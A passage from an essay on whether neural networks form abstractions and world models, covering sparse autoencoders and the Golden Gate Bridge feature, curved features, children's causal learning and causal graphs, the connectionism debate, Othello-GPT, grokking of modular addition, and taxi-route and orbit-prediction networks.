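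Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks and thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over. Superposition would explain why single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. But a model could also produce such units without superposition, if its features were at right angles to each other and not aligned with the units.

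### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

If features overlap, nobody can find them by looking at one unit at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to pull the features apart. For each activation vector x it computes a long list of readings, each of the form w · x + b with negative values set to zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up directions, one for each reading. Training minimises

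(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (amount of activity in the list)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The list is much longer than x, so without the penalty the autoencoder could just copy x. The penalty pushes it to account for each vector with only a few active readings. For the arrows in the plane, the ideal result would be three readings, one for each arrow. Researchers then look at the texts that produce the highest values of a reading and try to name the feature it stands for.

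Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had about 33.5 million readings. One of them was high for references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect ones such as "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to references in other languages and to pictures of the bridge. It seemed fairly specific, because it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present.

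The researchers then fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model had replied that it had none, but the altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. Anthropic announced a public version in *Golden Gate Claude*. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reports asking it to name a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

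The experiment shows that this direction affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the direction normally does, because the direction's activity never reaches ten times its usual maximum without intervention. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the feature's name, because most of the time when the feature is active, it is only weakly active and the text has nothing to do with the bridge. As a reader replied in the discussion of the critique, other parts of the model may combine this weak activity with other features, in which case it is not just noise and the name doesn't fully explain what the feature does.

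### Features of the model or of the method

More generally, sparse autoencoders may find whatever features suit their training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 readings scored better on the combined measure of error and activity than the best autoencoder with two. So when a real feature appears to split into many finer ones, the method may be causing the split. A feature can also miss cases it should cover. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activated instead.

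People also readily see meaning in directions that have none. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose random directions in BERT's activations and showed annotators the sentences that scored highest along each one. The annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for BERT's own units and 14% for sentences picked at random. Related sentences lie close together in the space, so almost any direction will pick out some cluster of them. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained directions did clearly better on a harder test, which used directions to control how a model completed a particular kind of sentence.

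The features also do not generalise especially well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they were worse on average than an ordinary classifier at detecting properties chosen in advance, including when the test data differed from the training data. This matters less if the aim is to discover features nobody had thought of, because an ordinary classifier cannot do that.

These failures of the autoencoder make it unwise to assume that the model contains the same list of features, but the model could still have good abstractions that the autoencoder divides up badly.

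### Curved features

Some features may divide badly because they are not single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, represents things that vary gradually or in a cycle, such as temperatures, colours and days of the week. The activations lay on smooth, curved shapes, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. Sparse autoencoders covered each shape with many small, overlapping detectors, and no single detector revealed the shape.

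*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. If the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42, adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which is too long. The model's input is a sequence of tokens of varying length, with no image of the page, so it has to track the character count somehow.

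The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, most of which lay within six dimensions, although a linear probe still predicted the count very well, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using a separate dimension for each count, which would be wasteful, and using a single line, which would not keep different counts distinct enough. They also found ten autoencoder features that each responded to a range of counts, and they treat the curve and the features as two descriptions of the same thing.

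The strongest form of the linear hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, is probably wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for current language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes describing activations by regions, each with a few directions of its own. According to work cited in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), when activations lie along a curve, moving them along it changes a model's choices smoothly, but pushing them off it can destroy the fluency of the model's text.

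It is less clear that curves are basic. Shi and colleagues mention that a circle could instead arise from squeezing twelve correlated straight features into a small space. This dispute has limited bearing on whether models have abstractions, because a count stored on a curve is no less abstract than one stored on a line, provided the model uses it as a count.

### When a state is more than a correlate

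A model that predicts text well will inevitably contain patterns that correlate with what the text describes, and a probe may find them whether or not the model uses them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The smallest version of GPT-2 may be an example. Its vectors for the days of the week form a clean circle, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

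A probe can also miss information that a model stores, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. For example, suppose that a model stores two features as opposite ends of one line. If both are rare, a threshold recovers them almost perfectly, but a linear probe can account for at most half of the variation in either.

To count as an abstraction, an internal state must respond in the same way to cases that differ on the surface, as in the antonym experiments. Following recent philosophical work, *Mechanistic Indicators* adds that the state must help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds at the relevant tasks. Shi and colleagues set a still higher standard for the strongest claims on their scale of claims about features, requiring an account of a feature to predict the effects of changes that weren't used to construct the account.

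The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to varied inputs, since pictures and sentences in different languages have almost nothing in common on the surface. But the bridge is a single object. Another feature from the same model, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, might be a better example of an abstraction. The evidence about use is less convincing, because generating text that claims the model is a bridge is not success at any task. A more informative experiment would replace the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge with the pattern for the Brooklyn Bridge, keeping the activations within their normal range, and check whether the model's output now placed the bridge in New York.

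Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on the character count. For a line 42 characters long, they replaced the model's activations within the six dimensions of the curve with the averages for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They also found sequences of characters that disrupted the counting and made the model misjudge the space left on the line, as we would expect if it relied on the count. On some theories of content, these errors also matter because a state can be about something only if it can also be wrong about it.

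## How people represent causes and structure

A network that tracks how many characters a line has left is using a small model of the line. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) hypothesized that people also think with models, because the brain carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. He compared thought in general to the way an engineer can tell whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. The engineer translates the bridge and the train into numbers, calculates further numbers from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the real bridge.

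Some machines predict things in the same way. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers. It looked nothing like the sea, but it combined several regular oscillations into one that rose and fell with the tide at a particular port. For Craik, something is a model of a process if it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter. He thought the brain's models consist of patterns of excitation among nerve cells, so in his view a network can have a model.

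The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea in 1896, when he described reasoning as forming a diagram of the premises and noticing unstated relations in it. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the modern theory, Craik still thought reasoning followed verbal rules. Later psychologists, especially Philip Johnson-Laird, proposed that people reason with the models directly. Someone who hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right can imagine the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife, without applying any rule of logic.

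However, a model can predict well without representing causes. Engineers set up a tide predictor for a port using past measurements of its tides. If somebody then built a harbour wall, the machine would keep predicting the old tides, because nothing in it corresponds to a wall. Craik's definition covers both the tide predictor and a model that could predict the wall's effect, but only the second could be used to answer Woodward's what-if questions.

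### From intuitive theories to causal graphs

Many developmental psychologists think that children's causal knowledge takes the form of intuitive theories about physical objects, living things and other people's minds, which are everyday counterparts of scientific theories. According to Gopnik and Schulz's *Mechanisms of theory formation in young children*, children have much of this knowledge by the age of five. A child who sees her brother reach into an empty biscuit tin can explain that he wants a biscuit and believes there are some in the tin, and can predict what he would do if somebody told him it was empty.

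Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, compare causal knowledge to a map. An animal that has a map of a maze, rather than knowledge of only one route, can work out a new route when it starts from somewhere else. A person with a "causal map" can likewise work out the effect of an action they have never seen anyone try.

Causal graphs make this idea exact. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow from C to E means that changing C from outside, with every other variable held at some fixed value, would change the probability of E. The graph also comes with a probability for each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes. Once we know the values of those causes, we can learn more about the variable only from the variables it influences.

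Gopnik and colleagues give the example of a person who tends to sleep badly after drinking wine. The wine might cause the insomnia. Or the person might drink mostly at parties, and the excitement might keep them awake whether they drink or not. In the second case, the graph has one arrow from parties to wine and another from parties to insomnia, but none from wine to insomnia. The following invented figures for 100 evenings fit this graph.

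| Evening | Number of evenings | Sleepless nights |
|---|---|---|
| Party, with wine | 40 | 24 |
| Party, without wine | 10 | 6 |
| At home, with wine | 10 | 1 |
| At home, without wine | 40 | 4 |

Let C be drinking wine and E be insomnia. The person drank wine on 50 evenings and slept badly after 25 of them, so P(E | C), the probability of insomnia given that we *see* the person drinking, is 0.5. After evenings without wine, the probability of insomnia is 0.2. Seeing whether the person drinks therefore helps predict insomnia.

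Now suppose that the person drinks wine every evening as an experiment, party or no party. P(E | do(C)) is the probability of insomnia when somebody *makes* C happen. To calculate it, we delete the arrow from parties to wine, since parties no longer affect the drinking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this "graph surgery". Parties still take place on half of the evenings, and insomnia still follows 60% of parties and 10% of evenings at home, so

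P(E | do(C)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

Seeing the wine gives a higher probability of insomnia because it is evidence of a party. Of the 50 evenings with wine, 80% were party evenings, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Wine that the person drinks for an experiment is not evidence of a party. Giving up wine would not help, because the probability would also be 0.35. If parties led to wine and only the wine caused the insomnia, seeing the wine and drinking it for an experiment would give the same probability, and giving up wine would help.

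Observation can sometimes show which graph is right. In the table, wine makes no difference to sleep once we separate the party evenings from the others. But different graphs can fit the same observations. If wine did cause the insomnia, we might not be able to tell from these three variables alone whether parties led to wine or wine led to parties. An intervention can settle the question if it changes what it is meant to change and nothing else. The wine experiment would fail if half the bottles secretly contained grape juice, or if taking part made the person too nervous to sleep.

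### The blicket detector

To find out whether young children can learn causal structure, Gopnik and colleagues built a machine that lit up and played music when somebody put certain blocks on it. A hidden assistant controlled the machine, but neither children nor adults guessed this. The researchers told the children that blocks called "blickets" made the machine go. Three- and four-year-olds then watched an experimenter put block A on the machine, which started it, and block B, which did not. The machine also started both times the experimenter put the two blocks on together. When asked about each block, the children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B only 41%.

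The children could have got this result by counting, since the machine had started all three times A was tested but only two of the times B was. In a comparison task, the experimenter therefore tested each block by itself three times. A again started the machine every time, and B started it twice. The children now called B a blicket 81.5% of the time, so they were paying attention to whether B could start the machine without A.

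A child might still have connected the word "blicket" with the music without thinking that the block caused it. In another experiment, block B did nothing by itself and block A started the machine. The experimenter then put B back beside A and, while the music was playing, asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block, but 75% of the time they removed only A. In a comparison task where B had also started the machine by itself, their most common response was to remove both blocks. Gopnik and colleagues regard a new intervention of this kind as the hallmark of a causal map.

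Four-year-olds could also learn which of two things causes the other by watching somebody else intervene. They had to say which of two puppets made the other move, which they could not learn from seeing the puppets move together several times. When the experimenter visibly moved one puppet and the other stayed still, the children correctly chose the still puppet as the cause 78% of the time. If the puppet the experimenter moved had been the cause, the other would have moved too.

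It is less clear how the children did it. An associative rule, which strengthens the link between a block and the music each time they occur together, can explain the first block experiments if children treat a strong link as a cause. In another experiment, children changed their minds about B after seeing only what A did. The simplest version of the rule does not predict this "explaining away", but a modified version can. Neither version can explain the results with the puppets, because both require the possible cause to be identified in advance.

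In 2017, Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of what they see, starting from a basic grasp of objects and other minds, whereas the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. One of their examples was the video game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 900 hours of play, a network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. Another example was a program that represented a written character by the pen strokes that would produce it. After seeing an unfamiliar character once, the program could recognise other people's versions of it about as well as humans could.

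Comparing the hours is not quite fair, because the player also had years of experience with things that float, fall and chase. The handwriting program shows that a causal model is enough for learning from one example, but not that people use such a model. The children's interventions are better evidence that people do, since it is hard to see how the children would know which block to remove unless they represented what the music depended on.

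### How deep people's models go

People's causal models could be real and still be much cruder than Newton's mechanics. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then explained in writing, step by step, how four of the items worked, including the causes that connected one step to the next. Afterwards, they tended to rate their understanding lower than before. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

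Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that people don't become more modest merely because a test is hard. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" probably wants to know which button to press and isn't interested in radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses another possible explanation, that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up.

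Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concludes that ordinary people do not have worked-out theories of the world, and that their explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. He adds that scientists may not be so different, and that science succeeds partly because scientists learn to use what others understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists misjudge how deeply they understand things.

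People can still have a causal model of a device without knowing how it works. The children with the blicket detector did not know that a hidden assistant was operating it. They were still right that the block made the machine go, because the assistant started the music when the block was put on it. Much of what adults know about devices is probably similar. Most people know that pulling the slider closes a zip, and what to do if it sticks, but could not explain how the slider forces the teeth together. A causal graph can leave out everything between the slider and the closed zip, and people can still use it to predict correctly what would happen if someone pulled the slider.

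Mitchell and Krakauer's account of human understanding includes both "clear causal dependencies" and "strong mechanistic intuition". The experiments give much better evidence that people grasp causal dependencies than that they have strong intuitions about mechanisms. A language model that could predict the effect of pulling a zip's slider but could not explain how the teeth work would understand zips less well than an engineer, but perhaps as well as most people who use them.

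### Vectors and causal models as levels of description

People's brains have to store even detailed causal models in networks of neurons. Gopnik and colleagues describe children's causal models at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system works out and from what information. They do not claim that children have "little graphs in their heads", and they leave open what procedure the brain follows and how neurons carry it out. A brain or a language model could therefore have a causal model at one level of description and distributed patterns at another.

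In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used a distinction between levels to criticise connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. They agreed with the connectionists that the mind contains representations, but thought that these must have parts that are also representations. A conventional computer can store the expression "A and B", which contains "A" as a part, and use a single rule to extract the first half of any expression of that form. A simple network might instead have one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection between them. This network can also infer "A" from "A and B", but its node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A", and it needs a separate connection to infer "C" from "C and D".

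"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues mainly that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say only one of these sentences, but a native speaker can say both. The link between the two abilities makes sense if the thoughts have the same parts in different roles, but it is unexplained if each thought is a separate node in a network. Replacing the node with a pattern over a thousand units does not solve the problem by itself, because a distributed pattern need not have meaningful parts.

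But a vector can contain the necessary structure. Let John be (1, 2) and the girl be (3, 1). To record who loves whom in four numbers, we write the lover's vector twice in a row, write the beloved's vector followed by the same vector with its signs reversed, and add the two results:

John loves the girl: (1, 2, 1, 2) + (3, 1, −3, −1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

The girl loves John: (3, 1, 3, 1) + (1, 2, −1, −2) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

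None of the four numbers represents John alone, but adding the two halves of the vector and dividing by two gives the lover. Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives the beloved. For (4, 3, −2, 1), the lover is (1, 2), which is John. The same steps work for any two people, and a network can easily carry them out. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected to Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionists had often tried to represent structure in networks, so whether to represent it could not be the main point of disagreement.

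Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this reply. They argued that a network that manipulates structured representations is just a way of building a conventional symbol-processing system. A VAX, a popular computer at the time, also consists of elements that pass signals to one another and switch at a threshold, but we learn very little about the programs it runs from this. *Connectionism and the language of thought* presents their challenge as a dilemma in which networks either only associate unstructured representations or only implement a theory of thought that has to come from elsewhere.

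Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that intuition and skill, including fluent speech, depend on a system whose state is a vector and whose concepts are distributed patterns. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules they can state, especially when learning something new, but he rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. In his account, the exact laws apply to a network's units, while a description in terms of concepts and rules is only an approximation, and a good theory should explain when that approximation holds.

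Smolensky gives the example of a child who says "went" correctly, later starts saying "goed", and eventually returns to "went". On a symbolic account, the child has learned a rule for adding "-ed" that temporarily overrides what they knew about "go". On Smolensky's account, the same connections produce the past tense of every verb, and there is no separate entry for "went" that a rule could override. As the child learns more regular verbs, the connections that used to produce "went" are no longer strong enough to do so until further practice adjusts them.

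If Smolensky is right about people, much human expertise has the same general form as a language model's knowledge, and the causal graphs that psychologists draw describe that expertise approximately. This would remove the objection that a language model cannot have a causal model because it contains only vectors. It would not show that any language model has one, since a network can also store patterns that have no causal structure.

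If a language model represents parties, wine and insomnia with a graph in which parties cause the other two, it should treat a party as more likely when it reads that a woman drank wine, but not when it reads that she drank it because an experimenter told her to. To support the claim that the model has this graph, researchers would also have to show that it uses internal states for the party, the wine and the insomnia, as they did for the character count, and test unfamiliar cases to see where the graph stops being a good description of what the network does.

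## World states and rules found inside trained networks

Games, sums, street maps and orbits are easier to study than why people drink or sleep badly, because researchers know the rules that generated the data. They can train a network on the data alone and then compare its internal representations with those rules. Nobody has a complete account of why people drink or sleep badly, so it is hard to say exactly what a language model ought to represent about them.

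### A board that the network never saw

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, one with black discs and the other with white. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square.

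In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each game was a sequence like "E3, D3, C5", and each of the 60 squares where players can move had its own token (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and it was trained only to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

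Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

To find out what the network was doing instead, they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, which was not much better than on an untrained network. A more powerful probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. But such a probe can do some computing of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that the probe worked out the board and Othello-GPT did not. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so training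 had clearly contributed something, but the network might still have done only part of the computation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled this by training linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time, while linear probes for black and white were never right more than about 75% of the time.

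The recoding matters because the player to move alternates. If no one has had to pass, a disc is black when it is "mine" on an odd-numbered move or "yours" on an even-numbered one. No weighted sum of the two facts, whose disc it is and whether the move is odd or even, gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for black fails even if the network represents both facts perfectly. Representing colours would also have helped the network little, since the rules are the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues treat the failure of the first linear probes as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

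A good probe score can still be less impressive than it sounds, because much of the board follows directly from the list of moves. For instance, a square that has been played on is no longer empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline board on which discs never flip. The linear "mine or yours" probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline, so it must also have been reading the results of the flips.

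The strongest evidence comes from editing the activations. Li and colleagues changed them until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included. The edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which cannot have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations.

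*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* repeats Li's analogy of a crow outside a window. The crow hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves itself. Seeds on its perch are laid out like the discs on the board, and when somebody rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would be hard to argue that this crow was merely repeating sounds.

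### How abstract the board is

Under the definition of abstraction used earlier, a representation of the board should not depend on the notation. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training one network on two versions of Othello with identical rules but scrambled names for the squares in the second. The directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means the same direction, but a single rotation of the whole space raised it to 0.98. For random directions, the best rotation reached only 0.68, so the network had apparently learned one arrangement and used it for both notations.

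Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of games with different rules for flipping discs. The directions that represented the board in one game could be used to edit the board in the second game almost as effectively as the second game's own directions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

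An Othello board also has parts that can be recombined. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could represent this kind of structure without imitating a conventional computer. The vectors for "John loves the girl" in the previous section combined a vector for each person with a pattern for a role. Smolensky published a general version of this method in 1990. For each such pair, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, then adds together the tables of products from all the pairs. For Othello, each pair would consist of a square and its contents.

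Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that had to read Othello-GPT's board as a tensor product representation, which combines a vector for each square with a vector for its contents. The probe was 99% accurate with 52 numbers for each square and two for each kind of contents. Replacing a square's contents in this representation also changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require.

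This is weaker evidence than it might seem that the network builds boards out of separate squares and contents. Any successful set of linear probes can be rewritten in Smolensky's form with 64 numbers for each square, so a version with 52 is only slightly more compact. The experiment does establish that a description in terms of parts fits the network and predicts the effects of edits.

### Jet streams in a climate model

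One objection is that finding a board state inside Othello-GPT doesn't show that the network understands the board. A climate model contains jet streams, the bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, although none of its variables stands for one. Anyone who knows some meteorology could find them with a suitable classifier, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

*Mechanistic Indicators* gives three replies. The first is that linear probes can read the board, so it is not encoded in a way that only an expert could interpret. This answers the worry about Li's original probes, but a simple sum of wind speeds might also reveal a jet stream.

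Another reply is that the network's directions are laid out like the board, with those for neighbouring squares close together. But Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of this layout even in an untrained network, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the layout.

The third reply, which appeals to the edits, is the best of the three. Changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast, but the two effects differ in how specific they are. Later layers of Othello-GPT respond to an altered square as the rules of the game require, which explains why the network succeeds at the task it was trained on. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore treats the game itself, rather than the lists of moves, as the target of the network's internal model.

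As with the ripples in the pond, being able to decode something from a system is not enough to show understanding. The edits to Othello-GPT's board representation supply much of the missing evidence on a model-based account, but much less on an ability-based one, because Othello-GPT can still do very little with its board. It cannot play to win or count the discs.

### Adding on a circle

A network can also learn a rule that works for every case, which is different from keeping track of a board. The clearest example is a smaller network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13.

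There are 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on some of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, much like the program LOOK-UP with its table of falls. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". It happened only when the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions.

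By then the network was no longer using a table. It represented each number a as an angle on a circle:

A = 360° × a / 113

So 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°, the angle for 13. Dropping the full turn of 360° is the same as subtracting 113.

The network has no protractor, but it can store the cosine and sine of each angle along directions in its activations. It combines them with the standard formulas for adding angles:

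cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

It then scores each possible answer c, with angle C, as cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 if C matches A + B and lower otherwise.

One circle is not enough, because the cosine hardly changes near its peak. In the example, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the calculation could produce the wrong answer. A faster circle, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 40 times, moves each number 127.4° from the one before. This separates 13 from 14 easily, but now 61 lands almost exactly where 13 does. Adding the scores from the two circles solves both problems, because an answer has to do well on both:

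| Answer | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

With these two circles, 16 and 10 have the next-highest scores, both 1.91. Adding more circles widens the gap. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds in their networks.

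They confirmed the explanation by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They disabled the circle mechanism to measure how well the network did from memory, and disabled everything else to measure how well the circle mechanism did alone. The circle mechanism had grown gradually, long before the scores on new sums improved. The sudden jump came when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampered the general method. For much of its training, the network therefore contained something like both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but its answers showed no sign of EQUATION.

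*Mechanistic Indicators* calls the result "principled understanding", because one compact mechanism replaced thousands of separate facts and also covers cases outside the training set. This is reasonable on a model-based account, as long as the target is addition modulo 113. The network could not add modulo 114, because the modulus is fixed in its weights. Different training settings can also produce a different mechanism for the same sums.

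### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves well while representing little about the world that makes them legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board, but its moves are legal more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

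They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the network should allow the continuations that are possible in only one situation after the sequence that leads there, and not after the other. Such continuations may be many moves long, so checking one move at a time can miss serious mistakes.

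The main application was to New York taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues generated routes between real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections, and trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The networks nearly always chose a possible turn and usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the stricter tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' performance also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

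This became a standard example of a network that succeeds without a coherent world model. But in September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that one of these networks, trained on random walks through Manhattan, did have a map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also replaced the taxi's represented position with an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then turned towards the destination from the new position at least once.

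The map also included streets. When the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection and then supplied a turn, the direction that grew most matched the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. These results are far from perfect, but there were thousands of possible intersections. A separate circular representation, which the researchers call a compass, encoded which way the destination lay. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

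Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to superposition. The directions for 4,516 intersections overlap in a fairly small part of the space. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens. Interference can then make the direction for another intersection the strongest, and the network chooses a turn that is possible there but not where the taxi is. This situation was rare in training and much more common in the tests. When the researchers forced the taxi to take unlikely turns three quarters of the time, 25.6% of rides included an impossible move. Strengthening the signal for the correct position, or removing the interference, largely restored performance.

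They also examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activations placed the taxi at the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed Vafa's test, which checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both routes. At least for this network, it was a mistake to infer from the strange reconstructed map that the network had no good map inside. The analysis does not show the same for the networks trained on shortest routes. On an ability-based account, the failures still count, because a taxi driver who loses their place on one ride in four does not know Manhattan well, even with an excellent map.

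Some of the failures may also have occurred because the test required longer-range planning than the training did. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) removed that requirement and found that networks with more layers did substantially better, whereas wider vectors hardly helped.

### Orbits without gravity

People can use a good model of the world to solve new problems, but neither reading a representation from activations nor testing a network's routes checks for this ability. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the step from Kepler's laws of orbits to Newton's laws, which also apply to many other things.

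The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of the planets' positions. For solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They developed a method called an inductive bias probe to find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way when its data are compatible with many. The method is to give a network small amounts of new training and examine how it extrapolates, instead of reading its activations, as the probes described so far do.

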